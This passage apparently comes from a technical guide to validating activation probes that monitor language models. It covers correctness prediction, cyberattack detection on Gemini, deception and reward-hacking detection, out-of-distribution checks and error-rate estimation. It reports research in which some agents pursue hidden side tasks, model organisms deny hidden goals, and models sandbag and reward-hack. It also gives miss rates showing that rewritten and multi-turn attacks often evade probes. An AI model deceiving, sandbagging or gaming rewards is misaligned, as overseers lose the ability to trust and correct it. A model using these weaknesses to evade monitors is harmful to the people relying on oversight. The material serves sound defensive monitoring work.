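Stacey and colleagues did a similar experiment with probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. For their evaluation, ProbeDrift, they trained more than 2,000 probes. For each test dataset, they kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and changed only where the examples came from.

Their score is the one from the comparison of training labels, called the prediction-rejection ratio. It uses the area under a curve that shows how the average quality of the remaining answers changes with each rejection:

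ratio = (area for probe − area for random order) / (area for best order − area for random order)

For example, four answers might have qualities of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Rejecting them from worst to best raises the average quality of the remaining answers from 0.60 to 0.73, 0.90 and 1.00, which makes 0.81 overall. Rejecting them in random order keeps the expected average at 0.60. If a probe wrongly rejects the 0.8 answer first and then gets the rest in the right order, the averages are 0.60, 0.53, 0.70 and 1.00, or 0.71 overall. The ratio of the probe's gain over random order to the best possible gain is 0.52, so this one early mistake loses about half of the possible gain.

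The table gives the results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test datasets. Output probability is the probability the model assigned to its answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

| Source of the training examples | Probe on middle layer | Probe on final layer | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
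| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beats output probability only on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues tried 11 trained methods on these answers, and outside the training distribution only one ever beat output probability, by 0.59 to 0.57 in the second row, and that method itself uses output probability. An approver should therefore ask for this comparison, which takes almost no extra work, and a team can also fall back on output probability for unfamiliar inputs.

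The middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets from a different task than when trained on one dataset from the same task. The same was true for Gemma-2-9B, with scores of 0.30 and 0.11. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than a close match to the task. This is only a suggestion, because Stacey and colleagues caution that their steps change several things at once, including the length and difficulty of the answers.

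Some design choices hardly affect the score on familiar data but greatly affect it on unfamiliar data. The next table shows averages over both target models and a smaller group of datasets.

| Input to the probe | Familiar data | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Final layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | −0.05 |

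A team that compared the first two designs on held-out data from one source would see a difference of 0.01 and might choose the last token for convenience. More elaborate probe architectures added little robustness, although linear probes were sometimes much less robust than small neural networks.

Activations still carry information about correctness when the data change. Stacey and colleagues found that a linear probe trained afresh on each dataset could separate good answers from bad ones. But the relation between the activations and correctness changes, so a direction learned on one dataset is no longer the right one on another. Labelled examples from the new data might therefore repair a probe that has failed.

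Results are worse for long answers. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data, and output probability was no better than chance. Scores were somewhat higher when a language model graded the answers, but none exceeded 0.14 outside the training distribution.

Claims that a probe is robust are often based on narrower tests than these. Of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tried only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Favourable claims were often based on synthetic test data.

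### Long prompts and the repairs to the Gemini probes

A developer who knows a shift is coming can test for it in advance. Kramár and colleagues did this for probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, planning their data so that every test set differed from the training and validation data. Their validation data contained only short prompts. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and attacks rewritten as stories appeared only in the tests. The everyday harmless traffic also differed, with no coding requests in the validation data and only coding requests in the test data.

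To make the long prompts, they combined short requests with whole code repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A plain average dilutes such a request, and the repairs avoid this in different ways:

- A moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the average so far. The probe's score is the highest value this average reaches anywhere in the prompt.
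- A "MultiMax" probe has several sets of weights, called heads. For each head it takes the single highest-scoring token, and it adds up the results.
- The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the better versions, produced a variation on the MultiMax design.

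The first four columns give the share of attacks missed, and the last gives the share of harmless long prompts flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Rewritten attacks | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 13.55% |
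| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% | 43.97% |
| Attention, best short window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% | 1.72% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 1.17% |

The second and fourth probes have the lowest miss rates on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but they would be unusable because they flagged 75.41% and 70.49% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, as well as the long prompts. Taking a maximum over a long text makes false alarms more likely. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging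 over a short window reduces this problem because a single odd token usually has less effect on the score.

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can also handle long prompts if its training includes them. But the activations then no longer fit in the processors' memory, which made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe does nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. However, its designers were trying to fix this failure, so long prompts are a less demanding test for it than for the linear probe.

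Even after the change of architecture, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although the training data included multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts and classified them, missed 20.65% of the rewritten attacks and 13.51% of the multi-turn ones. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

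### Where probes have held up

Other studies have found that probes work well on unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, using only conversations generated by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets. These included medical notes, doctors' conversations with patients, statements about mental health, uses of software tools and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC was above 0.91, according to an abstract of the study. At a false positive rate of 1%, though, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the study did not test the probes against a different standard of what counts as high-stakes.

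Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used, half of them high-stakes, to the synthetic data noticeably improved the probes. With more such examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a game in which some players must hide their role from the others. Probes for dishonesty transferred to this game. They were trained on prompts that told a model to pretend to be dishonest, and had an AUROC above 0.95 on the players' statements.

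*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the largest study of this kind. It collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, in 28 families. A statement counts as a falsehood only if it contradicts a well-known fact or something established in the transcript, so the labels do not depend on which model is being probed. Most transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Very few come from the models the probes were built for.

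They then tested the probes on agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of computer tasks in which some agents receive a hidden second task that the user did not ask for. After each step, the experimenters insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and record the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". They measure suspicion as the difference between the two scores, which cancels out any tendency of the probe to score high or low in a particular context.

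SHADE-Arena and BashArena are far from the training data, which consists mostly of short artificial conversations. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models reading the transcripts without the agents' reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model used as a monitor.

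Three details limit how far the result generalizes. The agents had instructions to pursue the hidden task, and a model that does so unprompted may have different activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same episodes they tested on, so the 1% would probably not hold exactly on new ones. On BashArena they asked about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions led to false positives in long episodes, and an operator will not always know what to ask about. They say false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

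The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Each training set drew equally on all 28 families, so this shows that more examples help, but not how much variety contributed. Every probe did far worse on the smallest target model of each family. On the larger models, probe architecture made little difference except on Kimi K3, where probes that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98 and an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89.

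Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that nobody can recognise from the text. Chinese models sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes distinguished these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. That test excluded answers the judge was unsure about. Another test used eight model organisms that denied a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five organisms but fell to 0.63 for one. The probabilities that the organisms assigned to admitting or denying the lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. FAR.AI has since published *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic collection of realistic agent scenarios that other teams can use as an additional held-out source.

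### Transfer between kinds of deception

Deception covers several behaviours, and a probe trained on one may not detect another. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a model that has traded on inside information reports on the trade or answers questions about it. In the third, a model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

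Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most. A probe trained on the target dataset using only these components did well, so they contain enough information. Next, they looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. They added one component at a time, always the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset, and settled on 8 to 15 components. This shows what is possible with such examples, rather than what a team could achieve without them.

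Finally, they replaced the search with a method that needs no target data. A language model read the training texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice.

| Components used by the role-play probe | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
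| Chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider trading questions, which left little room for improvement. The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap for the reports but only 25% for sandbagging, the dataset furthest from role-play. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests the probe relied largely on features specific to role-play. The study used one small target model and one training dataset, so it's too early to recommend the method, but a team could try it without collecting new labels.

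Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and aim probes at particular kinds of deception. They report that this improved results on their evaluation datasets, and that the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples affected performance more than anything else. The instruction pair is therefore worth varying, along with the topic and length of the texts.

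Detection of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of its training or test objective by cheating, may transfer more easily. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in activation space found from simple synthetic code examples. The direction also responds to prose about gaming a metric, and the internet texts that activate it most strongly include a passage about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the reasoning.

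The company also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three sets of agent tasks. At 96%, a thousand runs would include only 40 honest ones. A probe that raised no false alarms on those 40 could still raise them on about 7% of honest runs in general. Before approving such a probe, a team should test it on many more honest runs, preferably difficult ones in which the model mentions tests or grading for legitimate reasons.

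### Which shifts probes have survived

Probes have coped best when the behaviour stayed the same and the setting changed. McKenzie et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both succeeded with this kind of change, as did the weather model when tested on storms in another ocean. Both probe teams deliberately varied their training data. Probes can also handle much longer texts if they combine tokens in a suitable way or their training data includes long texts.

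Probes have a poor record when the behaviour itself changes, for example from role-play to sandbagging, and when they must predict correctness on a new task. Rewritten attacks also remain a serious weakness. A good score on the original data is hardly any evidence that a probe will work under these shifts.

The size of the target model may explain part of the disagreement between studies. ProbeDrift and the work on principal components used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whereas the most favourable results come from models with 70 billion or more. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes worked better on larger target models, but nobody has repeated the ProbeDrift tests on a very large model. The Gemini probes show that a badly designed probe can fail even on a large model.

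An approval of the probe should list the levels of each factor that the team has tested, with the miss rate and false positive rate at each level. Before using the probe on traffic outside that list, the team should collect labelled examples of that traffic. A few dozen may be enough to improve the probe, but measuring a miss rate or a low false positive rate takes many more.

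## Recognise unfamiliar inputs and fall back on another method

Once an approval lists the kinds of input a team has tested, the operator needs a way to detect other kinds. A program can check a text's length or language directly, but inputs can also differ in many ways that nobody has listed. Unlike an emulator, an ordinary probe gives no warning when they do.

### Uncertainty far from the training data

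An emulator returns to its prior a short distance from its training runs. If the correlation between outputs at inputs a distance d apart is exp(−(d/ψ)²), where ψ is the correlation length, then the emulator's variance at a distance of 2ψ from a single training run is 1 − exp(−4)² = 99.97% of the prior variance.

A logistic probe can become more confident as an input moves away from its training data. If it gives a training example log-odds of 1, and each step of a fixed length along its weight vector adds 2, then ten steps raise the log-odds to 21.

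| Steps from the training example | Emulator's variance, share of prior | Probe's log-odds | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 86% | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 5 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 100% | 9 | 0.9999 |

If the activation instead moves at right angles to the weights, the score stays at 0.73 no matter how far the activation moves. How close a score is to 0 or 1 therefore doesn't indicate whether the input is familiar.

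Small neural networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this almost always happens with ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative values with zero. Far enough out along a straight line, each unit stays either on or off, so the network reduces to a weighted sum that grows with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that dominates the others far from the data. This helps at great distances, but unfamiliar activations may not be that far away.

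Returning to the prior is only safe if the prior is reasonable. The four-run emulator of 0.1x + cos(x) had its last run at x = 6. At x = 9, two correlation lengths beyond that, it predicts 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the true value is −0.01. At x = 30 it predicts 0 with the same standard deviation, but the true value is 3.15, more than four standard deviations away, because the prior leaves out the upward trend. Bastos and O’Hagan also give a formula for emulators that estimate the trend from the runs, with an extra variance term that keeps growing with distance if the trend slopes.

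The Gaussian process probes of Wang and colleagues show this behaviour on activations and detect out-of-distribution data about as well as classic methods. A team can also keep its existing probe and add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Distance from the training activations

The usual check is the Mahalanobis distance, here from an activation to the mean of the training activations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version for a filter that separates safe from unsafe prompts:

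1. Average the activations over the tokens of each training text.
2. Compute one mean for the safe texts, one for the unsafe texts, and a single covariance matrix for both.
3. For a new text, compute the distance to each mean and keep the smaller one.
4. If it exceeds a fixed threshold, treat the text as unfamiliar.

The check needs little computation. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the check takes about 17 million multiplications per text, while a target model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion per token.

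Estimating the covariance matrix is harder because, with 1,800 training texts and 4,096 numbers, the matrix has no inverse. If the team uses the standard substitute, the pseudo-inverse, all the training texts are normally at exactly the same distance from their overall mean. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, first reduces the activations to their principal components and then applies shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one.

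The team should set the threshold using familiar texts held out from fitting the mean and covariance, or it will be too low. With 1,800 training texts and 900 numbers per activation, new texts of the same kind would have about twice the squared distance of the training texts, assuming normally distributed activations. If the team chooses the distance that 99% of the held-out texts stay within, about 1% of familiar traffic will go to the fallback. With 2,000 held-out texts, this threshold depends on the 20 most distant ones.

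*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging over tokens can also hide what is unusual about a text. If one text has a value of 0 at every token and another alternates between −5 and 5, both average 0. A short attack inside a very long prompt would barely change the average.

There is some evidence that an input's distance from the training data is a useful warning of prediction errors. *Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness* (2024) found that errors tended to rise with Mahalanobis distance in an experiment with a surrogate for physical data.

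The results for language models are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name from another. They fitted their detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

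The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment. Llama had learned the faulty rule on both of those tasks, so the detectors missed a real change in how it answered.

### Disagreement between probes

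Probes trained on the same labels will agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. A team can train ten probes, score each input with all of them, and treat the input as unfamiliar if the scores are too spread out. It can set the threshold from the spread on held-out familiar texts, as it would for distances. If the probes are linear, the team needs to train each one on a different random sample of the training conversations, because changing only the random starting point may not make them differ.

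*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) notes that ensembles of whole models require training several models and running each one. Ensembles of probes avoid most of this computation because the target model computes its activations only once. Ten linear probes add about 41,000 multiplications per activation.

The team should measure the probes' spread in log-odds rather than in scores. Suppose three probes give log-odds of 2, 2.5 and 3, which correspond to scores of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.95. For an input ten times further out, the log-odds might be 20, 25 and 30. The log-odds now differ ten times as much, but all three scores round to 1, so the probes seem to agree.

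Disagreement within an ensemble also becomes a weaker warning as the training set grows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart using features from an image network. With more training images, the plausible weights became more alike, and the classifier's ability to recognise unfamiliar images fell towards that of a single fitted model. Adding labels can therefore make a probe more accurate while making its ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

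### Density estimates

A density estimate models how common each kind of activation is in the training data, and the check flags inputs whose activations fall in sparse regions. With a single normal distribution, this gives the same ranking as the Mahalanobis distance. More flexible methods need extra storage or training. The local outlier factor compares the density of training points around the input with the density around its neighbours, so the team has to store all the training activations. A normalising flow is another neural network, which the team has to train to transform the activations into a simple distribution.

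The extra effort brought little benefit in Johnston and colleagues' tests. On Llama, the local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 0.762, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, and the flow's density had only 0.581. The local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance gave highly correlated results across tasks and layers (0.97), so running both would probably add little.

A more accurate density can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar values is the same at −2 and 2, so it makes them equally suspicious, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Using this density as the detector gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking the values from low to high gives 0.921. But that ranking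 requires knowing which side the unfamiliar values lie on.

### Is every new input an extrapolation?

In high dimension, what counts as far from the data is less clear than it seems. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation only if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, that is, if it is a weighted average of them. They argue that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never do.

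If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem shows that the training set must exceed about 2^(d/2)/d points before a new point is likely to fall inside its convex hull. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and roughly 10⁶¹³ for 4,096. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of the ball's volume is near its edge. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 63% of the volume.

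Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations. They took an image network's activations for a million training images and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull, but this dropped to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

The claim is therefore correct under their definition, and for most probes there is a simpler reason. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat and a new point will almost never lie in it. However, probes often do well on held-out texts from the training datasets, which also lie outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues likewise conclude that lying outside the hull does not indicate poor generalisation. An operator who rejected every input outside the hull would reject practically all traffic.

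Whether an input is an extrapolation also depends on which numbers are compared with the training data. A linear probe's score depends only on the weighted sum w·x, and this sum can be within the training range even when the text is outside the convex hull of the training examples in 4,096 dimensions. With 1,800 training examples, a new text of the same kind has a weighted sum within the training range 99.9% of the time.

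Distance thresholds have a milder form of the problem. If activations have 100 components and follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Almost no familiar text is close to the mean, so a text counts as distant only if it is farther from the mean than familiar texts usually are.

A check that combines many components of the activations can miss a large shift in one of them. Suppose a new kind of text shifts every activation by three standard deviations along one of 100 components, and each check's threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar texts. A check on that component alone would flag about 66% of the new texts, but a check on all 100 together would flag only about 5%, because ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the shift.

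Li and colleagues saw this effect in image networks. Keeping only the most useful components raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best components for one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others. A team can't choose the best components in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input it will get, but it does know the direction of its probe's weights, so it should check the range of w·x separately from the overall distance.

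### Familiar inputs with wrong predictions

All these checks use only the activations, but a probe's error also depends on how the activations relate to the behaviour. For example, high values of a feature might go with correct answers in the training data and wrong answers in new data, even though the feature has the same distribution in both. Every distance, density and disagreement would be unchanged, but the probe would rank the answers backwards. Stacey and colleagues found that this relation appears to change between datasets. When the activations look the same, only labelled examples of the new data can reveal such a change.

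*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how a distance check rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly and accepts wrong predictions on inputs that resemble the training data. In tests on medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distance-based methods were better than the model's own confidence at finding unfamiliar inputs but worse at finding wrong predictions. Rejecting inputs by distance could even lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

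The features may also fail to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. This is probably less of a problem for language models, which learn from far more varied data.

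Before relying on a distance check, a team can test it on the kinds of input held out earlier, such as long prompts or one language. The team can then sort these inputs by distance and compare the probe's error in the nearest and furthest quarters. If the errors are similar, the check may detect unfamiliar inputs but won't help the team decide when to distrust the probe.

### Hybrid Back-Off

Recognising an unfamiliar input is useful only if there is a better option than trusting the surrogate. For probes that predict whether an answer is correct, Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off method relies more on output probability as the Mahalanobis distance grows.

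The method ranks the new input's distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1 to get R, a number between 0 and 1. The weights are then

weight on output probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, otherwise 1

weight on the probe = 1 − weight on output probability

When an input is closer than nearly all the training examples, the probe and the fallback get almost equal weight. At R = 0.25 the probe's weight is 0.25 and the fallback's is 0.75, and beyond the median training distance the probe gets no weight. Even if new inputs had the same distribution of distances as the training examples, the probe's average weight would be only one-eighth.

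The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is the best possible.

| Answers | Source of the training examples | Probe on middle layer | Output probability | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama, short | Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama, short | Three larger shifts | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
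| Gemma, short | Same dataset | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, short | Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, short | Three larger shifts | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, long | Same dataset | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Llama, long | All four shifts | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Gemma, long | Same dataset | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, long | All four shifts | −0.05 to 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 to −0.05 |

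For short answers, Hybrid Back-Off does much better than the probe alone when the data change. Under the three larger shifts, it scores exactly the same as output probability, so the gain comes from no longer using the probe. Under the smallest shift, it does better than output probability on Llama but worse than it on Gemma. Its clearest advantage is on familiar data, where it does better than both of its components. Stacey and colleagues used one of the three short-answer datasets to choose between two versions of the method. Without that dataset, the 0.61 for Llama falls to 0.59.

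For long answers, the method makes predictions worse on familiar data because it gives most of the weight to output probability, which is no better than chance for such answers. Recognising an unfamiliar input doesn't help if the fallback fails too.

The probe's score and the output probability are on different scales, so Hybrid Back-Off converts each to its rank in the whole test set before combining them. A live monitor can't do this because it has to judge each answer as it arrives. It could rank new scores against a stored set of earlier ones, but the team would have to test that version separately, because the ranks would shift if new traffic stopped resembling the stored set.

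Output probability is not always a better choice than a probe on unfamiliar data. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven sets of short questions and tested them on individual factual claims from long texts. On Qwen, probes that used compact summaries of the model's internal signals were among the best methods on average. On Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training were often as good or better. Several probes performed close to chance in some subject areas, and some confident errors remained. A team should therefore measure the error of both the probe and the fallback on unfamiliar inputs.

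For many other behaviours, output probability can't replace the probe. For example, the probability a model gives to its reply doesn't show whether the user is planning a cyberattack or whether the reply is deceptive. For these behaviours, the fallback has to be another reader, such as a larger model or a person, and the distance threshold also determines how many cases that reader receives.

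## Estimate the error rate to expect in deployment

After a team sends unfamiliar inputs to a fallback, an approver still needs to know how often the surrogate will be wrong on the familiar ones. The error rate on the test set is a starting point, but it comes from a limited number of cases, with a far larger share of attacks than live traffic contains. The next kind of attack may also have a quite different miss rate, and some causes of error may not show up in any test. A team can allow for each of these problems, though the last takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

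### Sampling error

Suppose a probe raises no alarm on n harmless test cases. If its true false positive rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 30,000 harmless cases produce no alarm, the false positive rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. With only 300 such cases, the upper bound rises to 1%.

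For k alarms, the exact binomial bound is the rate at which k or fewer alarms would occur 5% of the time. Even a few alarms make it much harder to show that the rate is low.

| Alarms on harmless test cases | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The same calculation works for miss rates, but attacks are harder to collect. The percentages that Kramár and colleagues report for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, of which their selected probe missed 7. If that is the size, the probe's 3.03% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%.

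These bounds assume that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the cases. A team that uses the same cases to choose the threshold needs a stricter rule, which Gao (2026) applies to activation probes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If five of 100 harmless cases exceed the chosen threshold, the true false positive rate will be above 5% about 62% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5%, the team can let only one of the 100 cases exceed the threshold, or four if the limit is 10%. With fewer than 59 cases, no threshold can meet the 5% limit at this confidence. One of Gao's four experiments had only 23 harmless cases, so no threshold met the rule and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

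Some published guarantees are too loose for rates this low. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a general inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. This adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the target rate, where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. For 30,000 cases and δ = 5%, the added term is 0.78 percentage points, which is 78 times the 0.01% limit that the exact bound can establish.

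The team also has to count errors in the units that matter to the operator. A probe that scores an agent's task at ten steps, with a 5% false positive rate per step, raises a false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks if false positives at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, Gao notes, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The simplest solution is to keep only the highest score from each task, so that each task counts as one case.

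### Base rate

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe has the selected Gemini probe's error rates on short inputs, a false positive rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 8.6%. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, and the probe catches about 91 of them. It also flags about 7,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only one alarm in 78 is real. In general, if π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

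share of alarms that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

| Base rate | True alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,140 | 6,930 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 7,000 | 0.13% |

Test sets hide this problem because about half of their cases are usually positive. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested an email filter on a set that was about half phishing and spam, and 99.2% of the emails the filter flagged were unwanted. In a simulated inbox with 2% unwanted email, that share fell to 70.7% with the same filter and threshold.

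At a base rate of one in 10,000, the Gemini probe's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.7% to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 33,000 harmless cases with no alarms.

The false positive rate also depends on what the harmless traffic contains. The 0.7% rate is for coding requests, but the same probe flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If such questions make up 5% of an operator's harmless traffic and the rest is coding requests, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 6.71% = 1.0%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests instead of 7,000. An operator can estimate this share from a sample of its own traffic.

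Operators rarely know the base rate and can't infer it from the number of alarms. In the example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate changes the expected number of alarms by 100, which equals the number of attacks. Operators need people to review a sample of the alarms, and should calculate the workload for several plausible base rates.

### Spread across distributions

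The 8.6% miss rate is for short attacks, and the selected Gemini probe did much better or worse on other kinds. An approver who expects new kinds of attack can treat the five published miss rates as a small sample and calculate a prediction interval for a sixth. The calculation uses log-odds because an interval calculated from the raw rates could extend below zero.

| Attack set | Miss rate | Log-odds |
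|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | −2.37 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.03% | −3.47 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | −1.03 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | −3.70 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | −0.30 |

The log-odds have a mean of −2.17 and a standard deviation s of 1.49. For k sets, the interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is 2.78 for a 95% interval from five sets. This gives −2.17 ± 4.52, or −6.69 to 2.35. Converted back to rates, the interval runs from 0.1% to 91%. Out of 100 attacks of a new kind, the probe might catch nearly all or only nine.

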